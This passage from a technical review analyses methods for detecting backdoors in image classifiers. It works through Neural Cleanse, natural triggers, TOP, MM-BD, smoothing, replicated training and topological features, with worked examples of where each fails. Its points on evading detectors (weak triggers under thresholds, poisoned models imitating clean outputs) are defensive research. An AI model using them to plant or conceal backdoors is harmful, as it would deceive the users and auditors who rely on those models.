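The two middle sizes are 66 and 70, so the median is 68. The median of the distances in the third column, called the median absolute deviation, is 8. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 11.86, which would estimate the standard deviation if the sizes were normally distributed. The anomaly index is the distance from the median divided by 11.86. The detector flags a class if its index is above 2 and its pattern is smaller than the median, so it flags "airplane" but not "truck". With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, "airplane" would be only 2.4 standard deviations from the mean, because its own size inflates the standard deviation.

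In this example, the detector flags any pattern smaller than about 44. It would miss a backdoor if the smallest "airplane" pattern had a size of 46, and it would wrongly flag a clean model with a pattern of size 42. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* found in 2025 that weaker backdoors can fail to meet the detection thresholds of existing detectors.

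The threshold of 2 also doesn't account for the number of classes. A normally distributed value is more than two standard deviations below the mean 2.3% of the time, so with ten independent classes, at least one would fall that low in about 21% of clean models.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored models for digits, traffic signs and faces. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. They had poisoned four of the models themselves, at rates of 10% to 20%. They tested only one clean model per task, and two of the backdoored face models shared a clean original, so the experiment doesn't show how much the index varies between clean runs.

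One of the face models had 1,283 classes, and the detector flagged 23 of them in addition to the target class. If the sizes were normally distributed, about 29 would fall below the threshold by chance, but none did in the clean counterpart. With only one model of each kind, we can't tell whether the backdoor or the training run caused the difference.

For the traffic-sign model, the trigger covered 16 pixels, and the search found a pattern of size 14.7 in the same place. For a face model that other researchers had backdoored, the trigger covered 3,481 pixels, but the search found a pattern of size 311 elsewhere in the image. The backdoor in the face model let a much smaller change than the attacker's trigger move images into the target class.

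### Shortcuts that nobody planted

A clean model can have a shortcut because two classes look alike. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) report in *EX-RAY* that a 25 × 25 pixel patch resembling the eyes and beak of a junco, a small songbird, made a clean ImageNet model label 78% of hummingbird photographs "junco". They call such patches natural triggers.

One study found that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in the second round of TrojAI had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. TrojAI is a competition in which the US research agency IARPA gives participants a large collection of clean and backdoored models to tell apart. The classes in that round were synthetic traffic signs, and some differed only in a small symbol at the centre. A small pattern is therefore enough to change a model's prediction. CIFAR-10's classes differ more from one another, so natural triggers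 may be less common there.

A size limit doesn't solve the problem, because planted triggers in that round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues used a scanner called ABS to search for patterns of up to 3,200 pixels, it wrongly flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models as backdoored.

Their alternative is to compare what a pattern changes inside the network with what normally separates the two classes. Suppose a scanner has found a pattern that turns frogs into ships:

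1. Choose a late layer of the network. Find the smallest set of neurons for which swapping the activations between frog and ship images also swaps the labels.
2. Find the smallest such set for plain frogs and frogs with the pattern.
3. If the two sets overlap enough, or if each can do the other's job, treat the pattern as natural.

The table shows how many models ABS flagged alone and with this additional check. The TrojAI figures are for triggers shaped like polygons.

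| Models | Backdoored models flagged, ABS alone | With the check | Clean models flagged, ABS alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 2 | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| TrojAI round 3 | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| TrojAI round 4 | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| ImageNet | 7 of 7 | 7 | 7 of 17 | 0 |

In round 2, adding the check to ABS lowered the false positive rate from 39% to 3% and the true positive rate from 92% to 72%. Liu and colleagues allowed large patterns so they could test the check on many false alarms, so the rates for ABS alone are not its best results. Still, the existence of a shortcut was weak evidence of a backdoor in these models, and the features it used were much better evidence. The check assumes that a planted trigger relies on features that don't normally separate the two classes.

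### Perturbations that carry over to other images

In *TOP*, Huster and Ekwedike (2021) compute an adversarial perturbation for each image separately instead of looking for one pattern that works on every image. They then add each perturbation to the other images. In a clean model, a perturbation that causes one image to be misclassified often fails on others. A backdoored model has at least one direction that works for many images, and the search for a single image's perturbation may find it.

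With $n$ images there are $n^2$ combinations of an image and a perturbation. The fool rate is the share of these combinations in which the label changes. The fool concentration is the share in which the label changes to the most common new class. For example, if the label changes in seven of the nine combinations from three images, and five of those seven give "airplane", the fool rate is 7/9 (0.78) and the fool concentration is 5/9 (0.56).

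Huster and Ekwedike first measured ten networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The table gives the fool rate, then the fool concentration.

| Trigger | Convolutional network | Fully connected network |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.08 / 0.03 |
| Checkerboard | 0.30 / 0.15 | 0.50 / 0.34 |
| Watermark | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.68 / 0.66 |
| Three pixels reflected around their average values | 0.79 / 0.77 | 0.64 / 0.60 |
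| One pixel reversed within its range for the class | 0.81 / 0.75 | 0.67 / 0.62 |

The last two triggers change each image differently, and no flat surface separates images with these triggers from images without them. A linear model couldn't learn them properly, but they raised the fool rate of the convolutional network more than the other two did. The effect therefore also occurs outside the case that the linear theories cover, in which the trigger adds the same vector to every input.

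Larger tests gave these AUROCs:

| Models | Number | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, several architectures | 20 clean, 20 backdoored | 0.96 |
| TrojAI round 1 | 100 test models | 0.87 |
| TrojAI round 2 | 144 test models | 0.85 |
| TrojAI round 3 | 288 test models | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, four DenseNet architectures | 5 clean, 5 backdoored | 0.84 or 0.92 |

The higher CIFAR-10 figure comes from perturbations designed for image filters, the kind of trigger those models had. With five models of each kind, neither figure is precise. For the TrojAI results, Huster and Ekwedike combined measurements at several perturbation strengths and fitted the combination to models they already knew to be backdoored or clean. When they fitted it on one round and tested it on another, the AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.88.

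The clean models in these tests differ in more than their seeds. TrojAI's second and third rounds include 22 architectures and up to 25 classes per model. An AUROC of 0.85 therefore means that the backdoor's effect usually exceeds the differences between varied clean models. The separation might well be better against clean models that differed only in their seeds, but Huster and Ekwedike didn't test this.

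### How high a class's score can go

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, measure the height of a class's score instead of the distance to its region. Let $g_c(x)$ be the raw score for class $c$, before the network converts its scores to probabilities. The maximum margin of the class is the largest lead it can have over every other class:

$$r_c = \max_x \left[ g_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} g_k(x) \right].$$

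The search starts from 30 images of random noise and changes the pixels, within their allowed range, to increase the lead. It needs neither the trigger nor any ordinary images.

The target class should have an unusually large margin because the trigger looks the same in every stamped training image, while birds, for example, vary a lot. Repeating one pattern in training keeps strengthening the same connections, which raises the target class's score and lowers the others. In a toy experiment with two-dimensional inputs and three classes of 500 training points each, ten stamped points were enough to make the target class's margin stand out, and 100 made it stand out more.

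Wang, Xiang and colleagues also give an argument for a linear model that scores each training image's label at least $\tau$ higher than any other class. For a plain frog image, the "frog" score is at least $\tau$ higher than the "airplane" score. Once the trigger is added, the "airplane" score is higher by at least $\tau$. The trigger must therefore shift the difference between the two scores by at least $2\tau$, twice the minimum difference that training guarantees for an ordinary image. This argument compares two lower bounds, so it doesn't prove that the largest possible margin belongs to the target class.

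To decide whether the largest margin $r_{\max}$ is an outlier, the detector fits a Gamma distribution, a skewed distribution for positive numbers, to the margins of the other classes. If $H_0(r)$ is the probability that this distribution gives a value below $r$, and there are $K$ classes, the p-value is

$$pv = 1 - H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}.$$

The exponent accounts for the number of classes, unlike the threshold in *Neural Cleanse*. The detector flags a model when the p-value is below 0.05, so it should wrongly flag about 5% of clean models if the fitted distribution is right.

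Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained ten groups of ten backdoored ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, and a group of clean ones. They used one architecture per dataset, so their main experiments can't show whether the method depends on the architecture. Su and colleagues later found that the method performed well on small architectures and much worse on larger ones, with AUROCs as low as 0.006.

An AUROC near zero means the detector ranks clean models as more suspicious than backdoored ones, which could happen if one class in the clean models naturally has a large margin. Suppose nine classes have margins around 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and "ship" has a margin of 70. A Gamma distribution with that mean and standard deviation gives a p-value of about 0.0015. Now suppose a backdoor raises the margin of "airplane", one of the nine, to 80. The detector now includes the ship margin of 70 when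 it fits the distribution, which makes the distribution wider. The p-value rises to about 0.009, so the backdoored model looks less suspicious even though its largest margin has grown.

This is only a possible explanation for Su and colleagues' result. The search could also fail to find the largest margins in a bigger network. In either case, reversing the score wouldn't help an examiner who doesn't know in advance whether a high or low score indicates a backdoor for that architecture.

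### Smoothness around triggered inputs

If a stamped frog is only a small pattern away from an ordinary frog, one might expect decision boundaries to surround it closely. Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, found the opposite. They add random noise to an input many times and record the share $p_k$ of the noisy copies that get each label $k$. Their measure is the entropy of these shares,

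$$W = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

which is zero when every copy gets the same label. Suppose 250 noisy copies of a frog produce 150 "frog", 75 "cat" and 25 "deer" labels. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and $W$ is about 0.90. If 249 copies of the stamped frog get the label "airplane" and one gets "frog", $W$ is about 0.03.

In the experiments, $W$ was lower for inputs with a working trigger than for ordinary inputs, and patterns that the network had not learned as triggers did not lower it. More successful backdoors tended to have lower $W$, with a correlation of −0.77 across 17 cases on CIFAR-10. A test based on the spread of $W$ distinguished batches of inputs with a working trigger from batches without one, with an AUROC of 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST. An examiner would need to know the trigger to obtain these AUROCs.

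The CIFAR-10 comparison probably exaggerates the effect. Grosse and colleagues stopped training early to avoid overfitting, so their networks classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly but assigned more than 99% of triggered images to the target class. When a network has low confidence in its labels for ordinary images, adding noise will often change those labels. The Fashion-MNIST comparison is fairer because the networks were about 90% accurate.

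Patterns that nobody planted can also produce low values of $W$. Grosse and colleagues trained three clean and nine backdoored networks in each setting and used the search from *Neural Cleanse* to construct a pattern for every class. All the patterns worked, even in the clean networks, and produced the same smoothness as a planted trigger. Perturbations designed only to cause errors on many images, without a common target class, did not produce this smoothness. Smoothness may therefore depend more on how strongly a pattern pushes inputs into one class than on whether someone planted it.

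### What smoothness implies about distance

There is a mathematical connection between this kind of noise and distance. In randomized smoothing, a method that Grosse and colleagues credit to Cohen and colleagues, a new classifier returns the label that the original network gives most often under random noise. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of the two most common labels and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, the new classifier's label can't change within a distance of

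$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right).$$

This distance is the certified radius, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and the shares above taken as exact, the radius is 0.04 for the plain frog and 0.27 for the stamped one. Very low values of $W$ therefore accompany large certified radii. In that sense, triggered inputs lie farther than ordinary inputs from the smoothed classifier's boundary, rather than the original classifier's.

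The original network can still have a boundary much closer to the stamped frog. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 values has a typical length of 5.5. Paiton and colleagues found that a well-chosen change less than a tenth as long always moved ordinary images across the boundary. Random noise is much less effective because it spreads over thousands of directions and moves the image only about 0.1 along any particular one. For the same reason, an image can have a smooth neighbourhood even though removing a 3 × 3 square trigger, a change no longer than 5.2, moves it back across the boundary.

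### Learning a backdoor and model complexity

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, study how a classifier changes as it gradually learns a backdoor. They minimise

$$L(\text{clean data}, w) + \beta\, L(\text{poisoned data}, w) + \lambda\,\Omega(w),$$

where $L$ is the training error, $w$ the weights, and $\Omega$ a penalty on large weights. Increasing $\beta$ from 0 to 1 takes the classifier from clean to fully poisoned. The backdoor learning curve shows the error on triggered test images along the way, and its slope at $\beta = 0$ measures how quickly learning begins.

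Cinà and colleagues measure the complexity of simple classifiers, such as logistic regression, by the length of the weight vector. The weights of linear classifiers grew as they learned the backdoor. With a strong enough penalty on large weights, some classifiers stayed accurate on clean images but failed to learn the backdoor. Cinà and colleagues conclude that a classifier must become more complex to learn a backdoor unless it is already complex enough. For example, a flexible nonlinear classifier learned the backdoor without larger weights, and so did classifiers that separated the digits 5 and 2, a task for which the clean versions were already quite complex.

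The linear example with 10,000 dimensions shows why larger weights may not identify a backdoored model. A clean weight vector has a typical length of 2.236, with a standard deviation of about 0.0095 between runs. Adding 0.2 along the trigger direction increases the length to 2.245, just under one standard deviation. A suspicion score based on length would have an AUROC of about 0.75. Learning the backdoor always increases the length in this example, but the length can differ by as much between two clean runs.

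For deep networks, Cinà and colleagues report only the curves and slopes, because the effect of a weight depends on its layer. They compress the slopes to a scale from −1 to 1, on which all their ResNets score above 0.99 at the start of learning. Undoing the compression for one ResNet-18 with a 5% poisoning rate shows that giving the poisoned images 1% of their full weight lowers the error on triggered images by about 1.4, while 10% lowers it by 5.0 and full weight by 6.5. Deep networks therefore start learning the backdoor from a very weak signal, which fits the idea that they have spare capacity. However, these numbers don't show that the networks' decision boundaries become more complicated.

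The findings about smoothness and complexity are compatible because the region around triggered inputs can be smooth even if the classifier as a whole has become more complex. Suppose the trigger is faded into a picture of a frog, from a strength of 0 to full strength at 1. A clean model labels the picture "frog" at every strength, while a backdoored model switches to "airplane" at 0.3. The plain frog now has a boundary 0.3 away along this line, which is the shortcut. The fully stamped frog is 0.7 past that boundary, so small changes in strength don't affect its label. The backdoored model also has one more boundary on this line than the clean model.

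### Comparison with other clean models

The studies differ in what the examiner has to know and in whether they can separate the effect of a backdoor from run-to-run variation:

| Study | Must the examiner know the trigger? | Clean models compared | Did the effect exceed the variation between them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Yao and colleagues | No | One per task | Not measured |
| Liu and colleagues | No | Hundreds, with mixed architectures | Often not for the existence of a shortcut; more often for its features |
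| Huster and Ekwedike | No | Five to several hundred, with mixed architectures | Usually |
| Wang, Xiang and colleagues | No | A group per dataset, each with one architecture | In Su and colleagues' later test, it depended on the architecture |
| Grosse and colleagues | Yes | Three per setting | Not measured, since they compared inputs within a model |
| Cinà and colleagues | Yes | Clean starting points for different settings, not repeated seeds | Not measured |

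The searches for small patterns and large margins compare classes within a single model, so they don't require any clean models. This comparison removes differences that affect all classes equally, such as a seed that makes every pattern 10% smaller, but not differences that affect one class more than the others. If the size of a clean model's smallest pattern varied between 40 and 60 pixels when it was retrained, a backdoor with a 14-pixel pattern would still stand out, but one with a 46-pixel pattern would not.

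## Comparing a whole model with a population of clean ones

Another way to look for a backdoor is to train a group of clean models and check whether the suspect model is farther from them than they are from one another. In the largest test of this idea, Jia and colleagues made one error in 240 decisions. But all the models in each comparison started from the same partly trained network, which kept the random differences between them small.

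### Replicated training

In this setting, a client pays a cloud provider to train a network and wants to know whether the provider's server is planting a backdoor. The client has access to other providers as well, and assumes that a certain number of the servers, $h$, are honest and that the malicious ones don't cooperate. The procedure is as follows:

1. The main server trains the network in stretches of $k$ steps, and the client downloads the weights after each stretch.
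2. For some stretches, the client sends the same starting weights, data and instructions to the other servers. Each honest server follows them with its own random seed.
3. The client computes a model distance between every two returned models and sorts the distances by size.
4. Honest servers account for at least $h(h-1)/2$ of these distances. The client examines every group of that many consecutive distances and takes the group with the smallest variance to be the clean–clean distances.
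5. An honest server should have at least $h-1$ distances that fit this group. If the client can't find that many, it concludes that the server is malicious.

With 16 servers, eight of them honest, there are 120 distances between pairs. The client looks for the 28 distances that are closest together. Each server has 15 distances to the others, and seven of these must fit.

To decide whether they fit, Jia and colleagues use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let $F_1(x)$ be the share of the 28 distances that are at most $x$, and $F_2(x)$ the same share for the server's seven distances. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

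$$D = \max_x |F_1(x) - F_2(x)|.$$

If all seven distances are larger than all 28, $D$ is 1. Two samples of these sizes from the same distribution would be completely separated with a probability of $2/\binom{35}{7}$, or about 3 in 10 million. The client judges a server malicious if the probability of so large a gap, the p-value, is below 0.01. (The printed algorithm has this inequality the wrong way round, but the text is clear.)

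The same calculation shows why the method needs several honest servers. With three honest servers out of five, the client compares two distances with three, and the p-value is 0.2 even if the two sets don't overlap. The lowest possible p-value is 0.024 with four honest servers and 0.002 with five. In their experiments, Jia and colleagues needed six to reach a detection accuracy above 95%. For smaller groups, they replaced the test with an outlier rule whose cut-off they call arbitrary.

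The p-values are not exact. An honest server's seven distances are among the 28, and the client picks the seven that fit best. Both choices make servers look more honest than they should. Honest servers that started from a clean checkpoint had an average p-value of 0.689, while an exact test would give about 0.5.

### Distance between weights and distance between behaviours

The simplest way to measure the distance between two models is to compare their weights, but very different weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons can compute $2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)$ with the weights $(1,0,0,1,2,-1)$. Swapping the two neurons changes the list of weights to $(0,1,1,0,-1,2)$ but leaves the output the same for every input. The cosine distance between the two lists, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, is $1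 + 4/7 \approx 1.57$, out of a maximum of 2.

Swapped neurons cause little trouble in replicated training, because all servers start from the same weights and their neurons stay lined up. When Jia and colleagues realigned the neurons before comparing them, the distances hardly changed. A more serious problem was that a large network can acquire a new behaviour through small changes to its weights. When the malicious servers changed the weights only slightly, the parameter distances of backdoored and clean models overlapped.

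Jia and colleagues therefore used Zest distance for most of their experiments. Jia, Chen and colleagues (2022) had proposed it in *A Zest of LIME* for recognising stolen models. To compute it, one divides each ordinary reference image into segments, hides random combinations of them, and has the network classify each version. A linear model fitted to the results for each image estimates how much each segment contributes to each label. The network's signature is a list of the linear models' weights for all the reference images. Zest distance is the cosine distance between two networks' signatures.

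Suppose a frog picture has three segments that show the head, the body and the background. Their contributions to the label "frog" are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) in one model, (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) in a second and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) in a third. The distance between the first two models is 0.02. The third relies mostly on the background, so its distance from the first is 0.62, even if all three label the complete picture "frog".

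Comparing the models' outputs on test images would also measure behaviour, but *A Zest of LIME* points out that such comparisons depend heavily on the choice of inputs. Zest distance reduces this dependence by testing many variations around each reference image. It still covers only the regions near those images, so two models with a Zest distance of zero could have different boundaries elsewhere.

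The reference images contain no trigger, so if a backdoored model has a large Zest distance from clean models, it must behave differently from them on ordinary images with parts hidden. A hidden patch might occasionally look like a square trigger, but it can't look like a warp of the whole image.

### Eight honest and eight malicious servers

The main experiment used ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Jia and colleagues trained it on clean data for 100 of its 200 epochs, then gave the partly trained model to 16 servers, which each continued training for 2,000 steps, or about five epochs. Each of the eight malicious servers used a different backdoor. Three were BadNets-style attacks with a white square, a white stripe or a coloured flag. Three were WaNet, BPP and Adaptive Blend, which hides part of its trigger at random in each training image. For the other two, a second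 network generated the triggers.

All 28 distances between clean models fell into a single bar of the histogram, while the distances from backdoored models to clean ones and to each other were spread over a wide range. The backdoors had therefore moved the models in many different directions.

Jia and colleagues repeated the test 15 times with different datasets and training settings, which gave 240 decisions about servers. All the malicious servers had p-values below 0.001. The one error was classifying an honest server as malicious, with a p-value of 0.002, at an early stage of training. According to the abstract, the method identified 99.6% of malicious servers, but the table of results shows that it identified all of them and that 99.6% of all decisions were correct. A significance level of 0.001 would have avoided the error, though Jia and colleagues suggested it only after seeing the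 results.

Jia and colleagues tried five model distances, and all of them separated the groups in the standard setting. The five were Zest distance, the two parameter distances, the cosine distance between outputs, and a measure of similarity between activations in the final layer. They also trained backdoored models to imitate a clean model on the kind of inputs that Zest uses. This reduced the Zest distances, but they stayed outside the clean range.

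Two other results show that the method detects altered training rather than the presence of a backdoor. In some repetitions, the shared checkpoint already contained a backdoor, but honest servers that continued training from it still passed, with p-values of at least 0.148, because their models resembled one another. For one of the attacks with generated triggers, the distance from the clean models didn't depend on the attack success rate, and was just as large when the trigger worked no better than chance.

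A harmless deviation from the instructions might therefore also produce a large distance. The experiment has no comparison group of servers that made harmless changes, such as using a different kind of augmentation or adding correctly labelled images, so we can't tell how much of the distance comes from the backdoor and how much from training on different data in a different way.

Checking a whole training run this way takes a lot of compute. In one calculation, the run has 45 stretches of 2,000 steps. Repeating a single stretch on 15 additional servers takes 30,000 steps, a third of the main run. If the main server cheats in only one stretch, a client who checks one stretch has a 1 in 45 chance of choosing the right one. Jia and colleagues argue that a backdoor planted so briefly would usually fade during later training.

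### Longer runs, earlier starts and higher learning rates

Replicated training works when the clean–clean distances are small and close together. Jia and colleagues changed three conditions that could affect them:

| Condition on CIFAR-10 | Clean–clean distances | Effect on detection |
|---|---|---|
| 400 to 4,000 steps from epoch 100 | Close together at every length | Clean pairs stay separate |
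| Start before epoch 50 | More spread out | Lower p-values for some clean models |
| Start from random weights | Much more spread out | Accuracy falls to 74.0% |
| Learning rate of 0.1 instead of 0.01 | Scattered over a wide range | The clean group is hard to find |

The learning rate controls how far each step moves the weights. With a low rate, models that start near a good solution tend to stay near it whatever the order of their mini-batches, but with a high rate, a few different mini-batches can push them towards different solutions. At a rate of 0.1, the clean models were so far apart that their distances no longer formed a tight group. Jia and colleagues consider this a minor limitation because the client sets the learning rate and training usually uses high rates only at the beginning.

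That is reasonable for a client monitoring a training run, but the high learning rate matters more to someone who receives a finished model, because finished models have usually been through that early phase and keep the random differences from it. A learning rate of 0.1 is an ordinary starting value.

The starting point has a similar effect. The first mini-batches can determine which of several solutions a network approaches, but later in training that choice is largely settled. The 74.0% result comes from servers that began with random weights, but they all began with the same ones. Independently trained models would also differ in initialization.

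Even the longest runs, of 4,000 steps, covered only about ten of the 200 epochs. Small differences between runs grow over training, so starting from a common checkpoint and training briefly limits how far the runs diverge. The experiment shows that malicious training changes a network more than chance does over the same few epochs, but not that backdoored and clean models separate as clearly after complete, independent training runs.

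### Clean models with different initializations

Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) used complete training runs in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*. In their scenario, a consumer protection authority poses as an ordinary customer and orders a model from a provider. The authority knows the dataset and the training recipe, so it can train its own models for comparison. The clean ones differ in their initialization and data order.

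The backdoors in this study were semantic, so a whole category of natural images, rather than an added pattern, activates them. For example, a CIFAR-10 model might label every picture of fruit "horse". Berta and colleagues planted each backdoor by adding the images from one group of CIFAR-100 classes to one CIFAR-10 class. Each group has 2,500 training images, which gives a poisoning rate of about 5%. The poisoned models were as accurate as the clean ones on ordinary images.

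Let $\theta$ be the model under examination and $\theta_1,\ldots,\theta_m$ the clean models in the pool. The suspicion score is the median distance

$$s(\theta) = \text{median}\{d(\theta,\theta_1),\ldots,d(\theta,\theta_m)\},$$

which a single unusual clean model hardly affects. The authority also needs poisoned models to choose a threshold. It picks the one with the highest value of Youden's J, the true positive rate plus the true negative rate minus one. A perfect threshold has a J of 1, and guessing gives 0 on average. The standard pool had 14 clean and 14 poisoned models, and Berta and colleagues classified each model with a threshold based on the other 27. If a threshold catches 13 of the 14 poisoned models and wrongly flags one clean model, J is 13/14 + 13/14 − 1 ≈ 0.86.

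Computing the distance $d$ requires a set of inputs, a way to compare two models' outputs on one input, and a way to combine the results across inputs. Berta and colleagues tried five sets of inputs: training images, test images, adversarial versions of the test images, random noise, and "inverted" images. They generated the inverted images from the model under examination by searching for inputs that strongly activate a class but differ from its usual members. For a model that labelled fruit "horse", some of these images looked like fruit.

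They also tried five ways of comparing outputs, one of which records only whether the labels differ. The most reliable was the cosine distance between the raw scores, which can be large even when the labels agree. For example, if one model scores "frog", "cat" and "ship" as (4, 1, 0) and another scores them as (4, −1, −3), both choose "frog", but the distance is 0.29. The results below therefore don't show directly how far the decision boundaries moved.

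The standard deviation worked well overall for combining the distances over all inputs. It responds most to differences concentrated on a few inputs. If the distance is 0.01 for 99% of the images and 0.8 for the other 1%, the average is 0.018 and the standard deviation is 0.079. If the distance were 0.018 for every image, the average would be the same but the standard deviation would be zero.

The table shows how many of the 28 models the method classified correctly, calculated from the reported values of J. Random guessing would get 19 or more right less than 5% of the time. "Robust" models had adversarial training.

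| Pool | Test | Adversarial | Inverted | Training | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, robust ResNet-18 | 28 | 28 | 26 | 27 | 23 |
| Imagenette, ResNet-18 | 26 | 24 | 25 | 24 | 21 |
| Imagenette, robust ResNet-18 | 28 | 28 | 26 | 23 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 28 | 28 | 22 | 24 | 19 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt | 26 | 26 | 17 | 27 | 19 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 28 | 28 | 26 | 28 | 19 |
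| Imagewoof, ResNet-18 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 18 | 15 |
| VGGFace2, ResNet-18 | 21 | 19 | 15 | 24 | 8 |

Imagenette and Imagewoof are ten-class subsets of ImageNet, and Imagewoof contains only dog breeds. The VGGFace2 models had to recognise 100 people. On ordinary test images, the method was right in 231 of 252 cases. These images are unrelated to the backdoor category, so the backdoor had changed the models' scores on them by more than a new seed usually does. Compared with replicated training, this is better evidence that the difference survives a complete, independent training run.

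The results were weaker on the last two datasets, Imagewoof and VGGFace2, where ordinary test images gave only 20 and 21 correct decisions. Other inputs did better on each dataset, but an authority would have to train its own pool to find out which. Berta and colleagues had chosen the distance after comparing 100 combinations on four of the CIFAR-10 and Imagenette pools, so the results on those pools may overstate how well it works.

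Berta and colleagues recommend asking the provider for adversarial training because backdoored models were easier to tell from clean ones in the robust pools. With test images, correct decisions rose from 26 to 28, which could easily be chance. A real improvement would also be somewhat surprising, since Lei and colleagues found that adversarial training makes clean models disagree more often. The backdoor's effect may have grown more than the random variation did, but Berta and colleagues didn't test this.

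Berta and colleagues enlarged one pool to 50 models of each kind, set aside ten of each for testing, and tried thresholds based on two to 40 of each. Beyond the smallest pools, adding models helped little. When they poisoned all ten CIFAR-10 classes instead of one, the method classified every model correctly with every type of input except noise.

The method did less well on poisoned models whose training also kept their outputs close to a clean model's. In an experiment with 25 clean and 25 poisoned models, 15 of the poisoned models were trained this way. Inverted images gave a J of 0.68 with 28 reference models and 0.72 with 180, while ordinary test images gave only 0.39 and 0.48. Berta and colleagues acknowledge that a provider who trains for fewer epochs than agreed could also fail the test without planting a backdoor.

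The poisoned models' predictions for other unfamiliar images show their decision regions more directly. Many of these models tended to assign images from unrelated categories to the target class, including categories that the attacker hadn't used. Su and colleagues' maps show a similar effect, with the target class taking over distant parts of the slices. Clean models also assigned more unfamiliar images to some classes than to others, so an unusually large share in one class doesn't prove there is a backdoor. The added images also made the target class 50% larger, and Berta and colleagues didn't compare the results with those from adding 2,500 genuine horse images.

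They decided against comparing labels near the decision boundary, which is how IPGuard, an earlier method, recognises stolen models. Its developers found that a new initialization alone produced very different boundaries. Comparing labels there is therefore useful for telling a copied model from an independently trained one, but unsuitable for finding backdoors.

### Correlations between neurons

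*Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks* (2021) compares the models' internal activity. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues recorded how strongly each neuron responded to many images and calculated the correlation $\rho$ between every pair of neurons. They defined the distance between two neurons as $1-\rho$, so neurons that respond to the same images are close together even if they are in different layers.

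A persistence diagram summarises the shape of this network of correlations. One starts with unconnected neurons and raises a distance threshold. Two neurons are joined when their distance is below the threshold, and a triangle is filled in when all three of its sides are present. As the threshold rises, separate groups merge, and loops appear and later fill up. The diagram records the thresholds at which each group or loop appears and disappears. The difference between those two thresholds is the persistence of that group or loop.

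For example, four neurons might form a ring in which neighbours have a correlation of 0.5 and opposite neurons have a correlation of 0. At a threshold of 0.5, the four sides of the ring appear, joining all the neurons into one group and creating a loop. At 1.0, the diagonals appear and triangles fill the loop, so its persistence is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5.

These diagrams don't measure decision boundaries, so two networks can have different diagrams but the same decision regions. Suppose we replace one of the four neurons with two identical copies and give each copy half of the original's outgoing weight. The network still computes exactly the same function, but the copies have a distance of zero and merge at once, so the average threshold at which groups merge falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

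Zheng and colleagues prove, for a simple case, that a backdoor can change the diagram. The data form four Gaussian clusters at the corners of a square. The lower two clusters are ordinary inputs, which the classifier separates into left and right. The trigger moves inputs to the upper two, where the labels are reversed. For the proof, the researchers construct two small networks by hand, each with two hidden layers of four neurons. The clean network only has to distinguish left from right, while the backdoored one also has to distinguish top from bottom and combine the results.

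According to the theorem, the bottleneck distance between the two loop diagrams is at least 0.9. This distance is the furthest any point has to move in the closest matching of the diagrams. Working through the construction gives 0.46 instead. The clean network has no persistent loop, and the backdoored one has a loop that appears at $1 - 1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.42$ and fills up at $4/3 \approx 1.33$. Its persistence is 0.91, but under the paper's own definition an unmatched loop counts for only half its persistence. The stated bound appears to use the full persistence instead. The diagrams do differ, but the theorem covers only one clean and one backdoored network. It doesn't show that training would produce these networks, or that two clean networks would have similar diagrams.

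A second theorem gives the number of inputs needed to estimate the diagrams accurately. It accounts for error from using too few inputs, but not for differences between training runs.

Zheng and colleagues trained 70 clean and 70 backdoored ResNet-18 networks on MNIST. With ordinary and triggered images as inputs, the backdoored networks' neurons merged into groups at lower thresholds on average, and their most persistent loops lasted longer. Both differences were statistically significant, and they remained so when the inputs were ordinary images with individual pixels changed, which an examiner could produce without the trigger.

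Zheng and colleagues then trained a second classifier to recognise backdoored models from 12 features of their diagrams. Training it requires models already labelled as clean or backdoored.

| Models | AUROC |
|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.89 |
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 0.93 |
| TrojAI round 1, ResNet-50 | 0.87 |
| TrojAI round 1, DenseNet-121 | 0.69 |

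Zheng and colleagues trained the first four groups of models themselves and used a poisoning rate of 20%, so the high values apply to strong backdoors. The TrojAI models, which other people had trained, had more varied triggers and poisoning rates from 5% to 50%. For the DenseNet models in that competition, the diagrams were 62% accurate, no better than an existing detector.

Zheng and colleagues propose an explanation in which a backdoor creates a strong link between an early layer, which recognises the trigger, and a late layer, which determines the label. (They call this link a "short cut", meaning a correlation between neurons, not a small change to an image.) On average, the links that merged groups spanned more layers in backdoored networks than in clean ones. But only about ten of the 70 backdoored MNIST networks had clearly long links in their most persistent loops, so this explanation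 accounts for a minority of the cases. Zheng and colleagues do not establish what distinguishes those ten from the rest.

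## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be told from clean training

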